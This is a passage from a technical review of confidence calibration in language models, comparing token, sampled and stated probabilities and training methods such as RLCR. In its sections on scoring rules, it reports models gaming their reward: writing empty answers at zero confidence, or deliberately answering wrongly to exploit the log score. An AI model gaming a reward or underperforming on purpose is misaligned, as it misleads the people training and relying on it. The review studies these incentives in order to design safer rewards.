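The intervention shows that these components help produce the high numbers, but a control experiment shows that they do not detect errors. Replacing Qwen's wrong answer with the true one lowered the measure of confidence by 8.50, while another plausible wrong answer lowered it by 7.71 and an unrelated phrase of similar length by 8.68. The components seem to raise confidence in whatever answer the model gave. That fits Kumaran's account of commitment, but it would also be expected if the model had simply learned the wrong fact.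 A model that had wrongly learned that a person was an architect should give low confidence to every other occupation, including the right one.

Steering may have reduced ECE only by lowering the stated numbers, without making them more informative. For Llama on PopQA, moderate steering gave an ECE of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146. Slightly stronger steering lowered ECE to 0.020 but raised the Brier score to 0.161, which suggests that the numbers had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues did not report AUROC, which would have tested this directly. Platt scaling of the stated numbers alone reached an ECE of 0.008 on held-out questions from the same dataset.

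### Information beyond token probabilities

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues interpret stated confidence more favourably, as the result of a sophisticated self-evaluation. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma 3's stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on the stated confidence. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than the answer's token probabilities.

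However, information that helps predict a model's stated confidence does not necessarily help predict whether its answer is right. On the same trivia questions, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. In Kumaran's multiple-choice tests without reasoning, stated confidence uniquely explained typically about 2% of the total variation in correctness that the signals explained, while token probabilities alone accounted for 42% to 87%.

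The case that stated confidence contains additional information about correctness is stronger when the answer's token probabilities are a poor measure of uncertainty. After a long chain of reasoning, a model often gives its final answer a probability close to 1, because the reasoning has already determined the answer. For the reasoning models Kumaran tested, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of the seven model-dataset combinations where he could compare them. P(True) might capture some of the same information, since it also comes from judging the finished answer.

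## Training models to state calibrated probabilities

Recalibration corrects a stated confidence after the model has written it. Developers can also train the model to state a better-calibrated confidence, by showing it examples with suitable confidences or by rewarding it according to a scoring rule.

### Copying measured accuracy

In the first demonstration, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers to arithmetic questions. They chose this task because GPT-3's arithmetic abilities differ so much from people's that it could not succeed by imitating human expressions of confidence.

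The researchers divided the questions into sub-tasks, such as adding numbers of a given length, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on 100 questions from each. That accuracy became the target confidence for every question in the sub-task. If GPT-3 got 19% of a sub-task right, all 100 training examples from it ended with "Confidence: 19%". The training set had about 10,000 examples, mostly addition and subtraction, and the answers stayed fixed. These targets are crude, because an easy sum in a hard sub-task gets a low confidence, and right and wrong answers in the same sub-task get the same confidence.

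The researchers then tested the model on two other groups of questions. Multi-answer questions, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100", were much easier for GPT-3, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% in training. Multiply-divide questions were somewhat harder than the training questions. The table also shows results for GPT-3's original token probabilities, a version fine-tuned to give the probability that its answer was true, and a constant confidence chosen to fit the training set. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins with equal numbers of questions.

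| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier, calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier, calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, fine-tuned | 0.220, 0.164 | 0.155, 0.190 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374, 0.337 | 0.104, 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337, 0.384 | 0.117, 0.071 |
| Constant confidence | 0.341, 0.311 | 0.153, 0.085 |

Stated confidence transferred best to the multi-answer questions, although it was too low on them because the model had trained on harder questions. On multiply-divide questions, its Brier score was no better than that of the constant baseline, and its calibration error was the worst of the four methods.

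GPT-3 may have learned little more than which questions look hard. To check, Lin and colleagues fitted a regression that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. GPT-3 had a better Brier score than the regression on multiply-divide questions (0.127 against 0.177), but the two were almost level on multi-answer questions (0.290 against 0.297). GPT-3 therefore used more than these surface cues on multiply-divide questions, but there is little evidence that it did on multi-answer questions. The scores in this comparison differ from those in the main results.

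### Rewarding correctness minus squared error

Lin and colleagues considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled than their own method, which they chose because it was easier to run. In such training, the model writes an answer and a confidence $c$, and the reward depends on both. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected squared error is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as shown earlier for the Brier score. This is smallest when $c = p$, where it equals $p(1-p)$.

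That minimum is zero both for an answer that is certainly right and for one that is certainly wrong, so a model trained on squared error alone can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0%. When Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used only the squared error as the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model wrote empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

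Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a correct answer. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward and its expected value are

$$R = z - (c-z)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2 .$$

A model that honestly states its probability $p$ of being right receives an average reward of $p^2$, so it still gains from choosing its most likely answer. Suppose one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. If the model states these probabilities honestly, the average reward is 0.36 for the first answer and 0.09 for the second. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% receives 0. Giving the first answer but claiming 100% confidence lowers its average reward to 0.20. The ordinary correctness reward would average 0.60 for the first answer whatever confidence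 the model stated.

### Why the log score can reward wrong answers

With the log score in place of the squared error, an honest answer earns

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) .$$

At $p = 0.2$ this is about −0.30, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated at 0%, earns 0. The honest answer earns more than 0 only if its chance of being right is above about 65%, so below that the model does best by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0%.

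The reason becomes clear from the rewards for right and wrong answers at the same stated confidence. At 20%, a right answer earns 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61 and a wrong one earns ln 0.8 = −0.22, so being wrong pays better. In general, let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Under a proper rule, a small change in $c$ around the honest value makes no difference to the expected reward, so

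$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)\big] = f(p) - g(p) .$$

An answer that is more likely to be correct never has a lower expected reward if, at every stated confidence $c$, the reward for a correct answer is at least as high as the reward for a wrong one. For RLCR, the difference between the two rewards is $2c$, which is never negative. For the log score, it is $1 + \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is negative at low confidence and falls without limit as $c$ approaches 0.

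Damani and colleagues conclude that the score must be bounded, so that a large enough reward for correctness will always outweigh it. The log score is unbounded, so a larger correctness reward reduces the incentive to give a wrong answer but doesn't remove it. With five points for a right answer, the incentive would remain only when the best answer has less than about a 2% chance of being right.

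A bounded reward is not sufficient if its weights are wrong. For example, if squared error counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer is $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. Some parts of the reward can also be unbounded. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a safe scheme that gives a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Its penalty for confident errors has no limit, but a right answer always receives at least as much reward as a wrong one.

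Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to penalise wrong answers on tests. With a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for errors, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above $t$. Across many tests with different thresholds, a stated confidence of $c$ can be treated as a decision to answer on every test with a threshold below $c$ and abstain on the rest. Averaging the scores with equal weight on each threshold gives the scheme above, while weighting threshold $t$ by $2(1-t)$ gives exactly the RLCR reward.

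The choice of weights affects which mistakes get smaller penalties. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, RLCR gives a penalty of 0.01 for stating either 70% or 90%. The evenly weighted scheme gives a penalty of 0.019 for 70% and 0.039 for 90%, so a model that cannot estimate its chances precisely should err towards caution. In experiments, Tan and colleagues found that models tended to show the bias that their reward favoured.

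Models trained with an incentive to answer wrongly do not always do so. Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1 with zero confidence. The model trained with the log score almost always gave that answer and had an accuracy of 0, while the RLCR model reached 34.4%. On real questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the log-score model reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. This may be because the toy prompt pointed out the loophole, which a model that normally tries to answer would rarely find by itself. Tan and colleagues did find models exploiting unsafe rewards on practical datasets, though only on some questions.

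### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with paragraphs of text, two of which contain the facts needed for the answer. The researchers removed none, one or both of these so that the model could not answer some questions reliably. The model wrote out its reasoning, its answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, then stated its confidence.

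The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone, with and without a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that estimates whether each answer is right. The unfamiliar questions come from six datasets of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Unfamiliar questions: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
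| Correctness only | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |

The model trained on correctness alone has the same calibration error and AUROC as a model that always states 100%. RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by about one point. Its higher AUROC matters more, because lowering every stated probability by the same amount would not have raised AUROC.

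Calibration transferred only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the error was 0.21. This is half the untrained model's error but still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. Training on mathematics gave similar results, with an error of 0.10 on mathematical problems and 0.25 on other questions.

The written analysis of uncertainty helped, but less than the reward did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its replies became less than half as long. When they asked the correctness-only model to write an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

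### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Another way to remove the incentive for wrong answers is to settle the answer before training the confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer first, treated that answer as part of the prompt, and rewarded only the confidence that followed, a whole number from 0 to 10. They could therefore use the log score without creating that incentive. They moved probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 slightly inwards because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

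They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and compared it with a probe trained to predict correctness. Each cell gives ECE and then AUROC.

| Questions | Before training | Rewarding Doubt | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.346, 0.586 | 0.023, 0.859 | 0.019, 0.817 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.448, 0.508 | 0.115, 0.665 | 0.210, 0.551 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282, 0.543 | 0.293, 0.639 | 0.482, 0.537 |

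On trivia, stated confidence became about as well calibrated as the probe and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, training improved this separation but not the calibration. Accuracy on trivia stayed at 63.1%, as intended. The method also reduced calibration error for three Qwen and Gemma models, though less completely, to between 0.09 and 0.15. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters.

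Wang and colleagues later compared the two methods on one model, Qwen3-8B, after training it on mathematics. RLCR had a slightly lower ECE on mathematical problems (0.145 versus 0.169). Rewarding Doubt had a lower ECE on general questions (0.240 versus 0.312), though neither method was well calibrated outside mathematics.

### When a model rarely states low confidence

Wang and colleagues trace part of the remaining error to how the model stated confidence before training. They sampled ten replies per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was mostly high even for wrong answers.

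This hinders reinforcement learning because the model learns only from replies that it happens to produce. Suppose the model chooses among a fixed set of confidence values, and let $\pi_i$ be its probability of stating value $i$. If $u_i$ is the expected reward for that value and $J$ the average reward, the gradient for the value's score in the network (its logit) is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J) .$$

A value that the model rarely states therefore gets very little reinforcement, however good it is. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 90% in 98 of 100 replies and 30% in the other two. The gradient towards 30% is then 0.007. If the model stated each value half the time, the gradient would be 0.09, about 13 times larger. When only 2% of replies state 30%, that value would usually not appear in a group of ten.

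When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, calibration error fell during training, but AUROC did not rise and the model continued to rely on a few confidence values. Afterwards, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematical problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. In the final tests, however, average AUROC on mathematics was higher after RLCR (0.82) than before any training (0.72).

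Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 replies to each question and gave each reply a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and 100% if the reply was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If 20 of the 50 replies are right, for example, right replies get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%, and the average target is still 40%. Before balancing, most targets were 0% or 100%, so the researchers drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the replies but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

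CalibSFT improved all five reinforcement learning methods tested. For RLCR, it lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning also lowered calibration error on general questions, but it reduced AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

### A failed attempt to teach a model its own success rate

Supervised training can also fail for lack of low-confidence examples. Cacioli registered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply the confidence that would otherwise take ten samples to estimate. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The paper calls these targets self-consistency, but they depend on an answer key, which isn't needed to measure agreement between samples.

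Under the plan, the training set included only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training on false statements. This filter removed 893 questions, most with a target of 5%, and left almost only high targets. The model already stated high confidence, and training taught it to do the same. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the registered rules required the study to stop.

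Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, a change he had not preregistered, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidences stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice with the format. But the model now almost always stated 5% or 95%, probably because 85% of the questions had either no right answers or ten. Answers given 5% were right 22.3% of the time and answers given 95% were right 77.1%, which makes the calibration error about 0.18. Relabelling the two values as 22% and 77% would remove most of this error.

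Accuracy fell by about the same amount in both the original and repeated experiments, so training on wrong answers does not seem to be the main cause of the drop. On MMLU, which the training did not include, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% and AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616. Cacioli treats these gains as only suggestive. Training also changed how the model formatted its answers, and he could extract an answer from only 66 of the control model's 498 replies.

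### Training a model to hedge in words

Training can also target the words that express doubt. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) created training examples from a model's own replies. They sampled ten answers to each question and, for a given answer, measured the share of other samples that did not contradict it. They rewrote the answer with a matching hedge, based on surveys of how people interpret such words. For instance, agreement between 55% and 70% became "likely", and agreement above 90% became "certain".

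The score is based on the gap between the certainty a reply expresses and the model's agreement across its sampled answers. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 with an ordinary prompt and 0.58 when asked to express uncertainty. After training on questions from PopQA, it scored 0.78, and the improvement carried over to two other question sets, where it scored 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

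Unlike the others, this method needs no correct answers, but it trains the model to match its hedging to how consistent its own samples are, rather than to how accurate they are. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time learns to call it certain. Reinforcement learning on correctness can make samples agree without making them more accurate, so a model whose hedging matches its samples perfectly could still be overconfident. The wording can also mislead. One trained model answered a question about a film's director with "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director", which reads more like a denial than a weak guess.

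Words and numbers can perform similarly if training fixes their meaning. Lin and colleagues got similar results whether GPT-3 stated percentages or one of five labels, and arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better as labels than "lowest" to "highest". But coarser scales lose information. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR to say only "low", "medium" or "high", AUROC on mathematics was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for numerical probabilities. On general questions, the words had lower calibration error (0.24 compared with 0.33) but still ranked answers less well.

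## Token, sampled and stated probabilities compared on the same questions

Tian et al. and Xiong et al. used different questions and prompts, and they reached different conclusions about stated probabilities and sampled agreement. Later studies have computed several scores for the same answers, but their conclusions still differ, partly because token probabilities depend on the prompt used.

### Semantic entropy

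Sampled agreement uses only the share of the most common answer. Semantic entropy, the best-known score built on sampled answers, also takes account of how the other answers are distributed. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) applied it to false answers in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Researchers sample several replies to a question, sort them into groups with the same meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups' shares $p_k$:

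$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k .$$

In the 2023 version, two replies belong to the same group if a classifier judges that each implies the other.

Suppose a model answers the question "Which city hosted the 1904 Olympics?" ten times. Six replies name St Louis, three name Chicago and one names Paris, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.90. If the other four replies had each named a different city, the entropy would be 1.23, but sampled agreement would still be 60%.

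Researchers must convert semantic entropy to a probability, using questions with known answers, before they can compute its ECE. It also applies to the question as a whole, so in the example the replies "St Louis" and "Paris" both get 0.90. If all ten replies named the same wrong city, the entropy would be zero.

### Eighty models on one test

The largest comparison comes from Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, who tested 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. They left out semantic entropy because of its cost and because they wanted a score for each reply. Their prompt asked for a short explanation, the letter of an option and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge its answer if it was unsure. They then took three scores from the same reply:

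- the geometric mean of the token probabilities, over the whole reply
- the stated number
- a rating from 0 to 1 of how certain the reply sounded, given by Llama 4 Maverick after the researchers had removed the number

On average, the hedging score had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC, about 10% better than the second-best method on each, but results differed widely between models. For all five OpenAI models with token probabilities, the token score had the lowest ECE of the three but also the lowest AUROC. GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.074 for the token score, 0.176 for the stated number and 0.166 for hedging, while its AUROC was 0.684 for the token score and 0.748 for the other two.

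Some of the advantage of hedging probably has little to do with expressed doubt. Small models often failed to follow the instructions. The judge gave those replies low ratings, and many of them were wrong, which raised AUROC. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, also saw the question and answers 78.7% of this test correctly, so it may have given some replies low ratings because it detected a mistake. Tao and colleagues tested the judge only on short sentences with hedging words, and acknowledge that its wider reliability is unclear.

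The Qwen3 models also answered each question ten more times, and the share of these replies that agreed with the original answer was measured. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | Token score | Stated number | Hedging | Sampled agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 24.8% | 0.579, 0.570 | 0.663, 0.526 | 0.356, 0.763 | 0.334, 0.628 |
| 4 billion | 52.9% | 0.418, 0.654 | 0.370, 0.691 | 0.328, 0.743 | 0.258, 0.735 |
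| 8 billion | 58.7% | 0.363, 0.572 | 0.320, 0.712 | 0.299, 0.732 | 0.226, 0.734 |
| 14 billion | 63.2% | 0.292, 0.700 | 0.266, 0.704 | 0.247, 0.723 | 0.178, 0.768 |
| 32 billion | 69.7% | 0.149, 0.688 | 0.228, 0.689 | 0.218, 0.705 | 0.082, 0.817 |

Sampled agreement had the lowest ECE at every model size. It also had clearly the highest AUROC for the two largest models, but a lower AUROC than hedging for the two smallest.

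As in Shen's tests, ECE for stated numbers fell with model size mainly because accuracy rose. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, and that sum is between 90% and 93% for all five models. The same explanation fits much of the improvement that Tao and colleagues attribute to reasoning. When Qwen3 8B used its reasoning mode, its ECE for stated numbers fell from 0.320 to 0.073, but its accuracy rose from 58.7% to 84.0% and the sum stayed at about 91%. AUROC rose less, from 0.712 to 0.764.

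Tao and colleagues also conclude that post-training improves all three scores. In all six Qwen3 sizes for which they tested both the base and post-trained versions, post-training lowered ECE for the stated number but raised it for the token score, for instance from 0.324 to 0.418 at 4 billion parameters. The base models were also far from calibrated on the token score. This does not contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, whose theory concerns the probability of an answer's meaning, because the token score is a geometric mean over a written explanation and not the probability of any answer.

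### Token scores in mathematics

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, examined which tokens' probabilities to use when estimating a model's confidence. The abstract of an ICML 2026 paper, *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, describes the same comparisons and nearly the same findings, so the paper appears to be a version of the same study. The researchers tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematical word problems: GSM8K, the harder GSMHard, and SVAMP.

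Some of their scores needed only the original reply. They averaged token probabilities over the whole reply or over the final answer alone, using either an arithmetic or a geometric mean. P(True) and Monte Carlo dropout needed further computation. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a network so that each run uses a slightly different network. The researchers kept the original reply fixed and measured how much the runs disagreed about the answer's tokens:

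$$\text{disagreement} = H\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t} p_t\Big) - \frac1T\sum_{t} H(p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution over the next token in run $t$. If one run gives a digit 90% and another gives it 50%, with the rest on a single alternative, the disagreement is 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102. A fixed decreasing function then turns disagreement into a confidence between 0 and 1.

The table shows ECE for two of the models.

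| Score | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K, GSMHard | Qwen3 8B with reasoning: GSM8K, GSMHard |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply, arithmetic mean | 0.053, 0.457 | 0.006, 0.144 |
| Whole reply, geometric mean | 0.117, 0.320 | 0.018, 0.128 |
| Answer tokens, geometric mean | 0.165, 0.615 | 0.042, 0.190 |
| P(True) | 0.097, 0.333 | 0.035, 0.183 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.149, 0.152 | 0.043, 0.028 |

Qwen3 got 4.2% of the GSM8K problems and 19.0% of the GSMHard problems wrong. The ECE of its answer tokens matches these error rates, as it would if the model had given every answer 100% confidence. Averaging token probabilities over the whole reply also includes the reasoning steps, where the probabilities were lower. In Llama's GSM8K replies, the running average of token probabilities tended to rise when the final answer was right and fall when it was wrong.

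The low ECE of the whole-reply scores on GSM8K depends partly on how difficult the problems are. Llama's accuracy fell from 82.4% on GSM8K to 35.0% on GSMHard, but the arithmetic mean did not fall nearly enough to match. Ma and colleagues evaluated the scores by calibration error and Brier score, not AUROC, so their results don't directly show which score best separates right answers from wrong ones.

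Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, but the researchers chose the dropout rate separately for each model and dataset, while the other scores had no such setting to tune. Dropout also took about five runs to give a stable result. Asking the P(True) question at the end of the original conversation, instead of in a new prompt, gave a similar ECE and cut the tokens processed by 88%.

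Recalibration removed most of these differences. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises, reduced ECE for Llama's answer tokens on GSMHard from about 0.62 to 0.06, and as few as 50 graded examples often brought a large improvement. The curves did not always transfer between datasets. One fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard, but one fitted on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.19 for Llama and 0.24 for a Qwen model. When a developer has graded questions of the right kind, recalibration can lower a score's ECE, so its AUROC matters more than its original ECE. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* found that the probabilities 15 chat models gave to multiple-choice answers were consistently miscalibrated, but were lower for wrong answers in models that did well on the test.

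### Why studies disagree

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested whether the measurement method alone could change which score looks better. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, giving 20 combinations. Each model wrote a short answer and a probability. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, stated probability and grade fixed, and computed the answer's token probability after different prompts.

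| Score, averaged over 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The stated probability has a better AUROC than the token probability when researchers read the token probability after the bare question, but a worse one when they use the original prompt. Changing the prompt reversed which score had the better AUROC in 13 of the 20 combinations, with clear statistical evidence in 8 of them. It reversed which had the better ECE in 8 combinations, all with clear evidence. The two token scores had nearly equal average ECEs but erred in opposite directions. The average token probability was 14.9% after the bare question, usually too low, and 73.2% after the original prompt, always too high.

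Most of the change came from asking for a short guess. This instruction didn't mention confidence, but it was enough to remove the stated probability's advantage in AUROC. This is probably because an answer's token probability also depends on how the model phrases its reply. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one answer and 50% sure of another. Without the instruction, it might begin its reply with just the answer 10% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. The token probabilities are then 9% and 20%, so the answer the model is less sure of gets the higher one. If an instruction makes the model begin with the answer every time, they are 90% and 50%.

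Kim and Kang compared how much several choices affected the gap between the two scores. The average gap after the bare question was 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC.

| Choice | Average change in the ECE gap | Average change in the AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question or original prompt | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Exact match or a looser grading rule | 0.181 after the bare question, 0.005 after the original prompt | 0.033, 0.027 |
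| All answer tokens or only the first | 0.054, 0.060 | 0.070, 0.026 |
| Method of estimating ECE | at most 0.027 | none |

Stricter grading reversed the ECE ranking in three combinations on science questions when the token score came from the bare question. Changing the ECE estimator reversed the ranking in only one. In a multiple-choice format, where answers are letters and their wording varies little, the AUROC ranking never reversed between prompts.

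When Kim and Kang scored the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, the average token probability after the original prompt fell from 73.2% to 27.3%. Scoring the reference answer is a mistake in this comparison, because the stated probability and the grade still refer to the model's answer. The mistake changed which measure had the highest AUROC in four to seven combinations, depending on the prompt.

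The models also stated probabilities for answers that came from elsewhere. They gave the reference answer only 5.6 percentage points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of cases they gave it less. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own answer about the same probability as the reference answer. Wording had a larger effect than correctness. On trivia, one accepted form of the correct answer received 11.4 percentage points more than another.

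Published comparisons differ in whether the prompt used to obtain the model's probability also asks for confidence. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 studies, of which nine used a prompt that did not ask for confidence and six used one that did. Tao and colleagues also used a prompt that did. Studies also use questions of different difficulty, which can determine which score is better calibrated as measured by ECE. The token score was usually better calibrated after the original prompt than after the bare question when accuracy was above 50%, but never when accuracy was below 50%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, raise a similar problem for comparisons between models, whose ranking can change once accuracy is controlled for.

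### Confidence when the wording or the answer changes

A useful confidence score should stay the same when only the wording changes, and change when the meaning of the answer does. *Calibration Is Not Enough* tests ten scores for both properties, using 11 models and four sets of factual questions. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across ten differently worded instructions that lead to the same answer. Stability is the same measure across sampled answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity compares the confidence in the most common answer with the confidence in the least common one. For example, if two samples of the most common answer get 90% each and the least common answer gets 60%, sensitivity is 0.3.

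Each cell in the table shows two averages over the models, first for science questions (SciQ) and then for factual questions about less familiar subjects (PopQA).

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.08, 0.39 | 0.68, 0.84 | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.92, 0.94 | 0.17, 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.15, 0.33 | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.18, 0.25 |
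| Stated probability | 0.15, 0.61 | 0.64, 0.66 | 0.99, 0.98 | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| P(IK), estimated from the question | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.68, 0.82 | 0.98, 0.97 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |

Stated probabilities hardly change with rewording, or even when the answer means something different. This weak response to meaning agrees with the small difference Kim and Kang found between right and wrong answers supplied to a model. P(IK) is not sensitive to the answer's meaning because it is estimated without the answer, yet it has the lowest ECE of the four on both sets.

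A simulation in the paper shows how that is possible. Suppose questions vary evenly in difficulty, and a predictor scores every answer to a question with that question's true chance of being answered correctly. The predictor is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83, but it can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question, because both get the same score.

High sensitivity is not always an advantage, because the measure counts any difference in confidence. It counts a higher confidence in the wrong answer, and it counts a difference between two wrong answers, which should both get similarly low confidence. In the same simulation, a predictor that randomly stated 0% or 100% had a sensitivity of 0.18, about the same as the token probability on SciQ. But its stability was only 0.72, so the two measures have to be read together. The paper leaves out sampled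 agreement because its tests already use repeated samples.

### The sources side by side

The table shows results from three tests: MMLU-Pro with Qwen3 32B, PopQA averaged over 11 models, and GSMHard with Llama 3.1 8B. Figures can be compared within a test but not between tests. A dash means the study did not measure that source.

| Source | Access needed | Cost beyond one reply | ECE: MMLU-Pro, PopQA, GSMHard | AUROC: MMLU-Pro, PopQA |
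|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, geometric mean | Token probabilities | None | 0.149, 0.39, 0.320 | 0.688, 0.84 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short question | –, 0.33, 0.333 | –, 0.80 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The network itself | About five runs over the answer, plus tuning | –, –, 0.152 | –, – |
| Sampled agreement | Replies | Ten more replies | 0.082, –, – | 0.817, – |
| Semantic entropy | Replies and a way to compare meanings | Several more replies | Not a probability | –, – |
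| Stated probability | One reply | A few tokens | 0.228, 0.61, – | 0.689, 0.66 |
| Hedging language | One reply and a judge model | One call to the judge | 0.218, –, – | 0.705, – |

None of these studies included an ensemble of separately trained models or LoRA adapters, so they give no evidence on how one would rank. Monte Carlo dropout is the nearest substitute, but its runs all share one set of trained weights.

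## Averaging stated probabilities in forecasting

Researchers can test a model's stated probabilities on questions about future events, whose outcomes cannot be in its training data. These questions also suit averaging, because many forecasters can answer the same question and none can look up the answer.

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues described an early system that searched the news, generated several forecasts per question and combined them. Its Brier score was 0.179, worse than the human crowd's 0.149. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of twelve models on 31 questions and found no significant difference in accuracy from a crowd of 925 people. With so few questions, the study could have detected only a large difference. The models' forecasts were also biased towards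 yes, averaging above 50% although the outcomes were almost evenly split.

Many early claims that models matched the best forecasters came from backtesting, or asking models about events whose outcomes are already known. Search results can then leak the answer. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives this as a reason to distrust such claims and cites a critique that raised the same problem with the Silicon Crowd study. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid this leakage by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

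### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Each round has 250 market questions, from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and 250 dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices.

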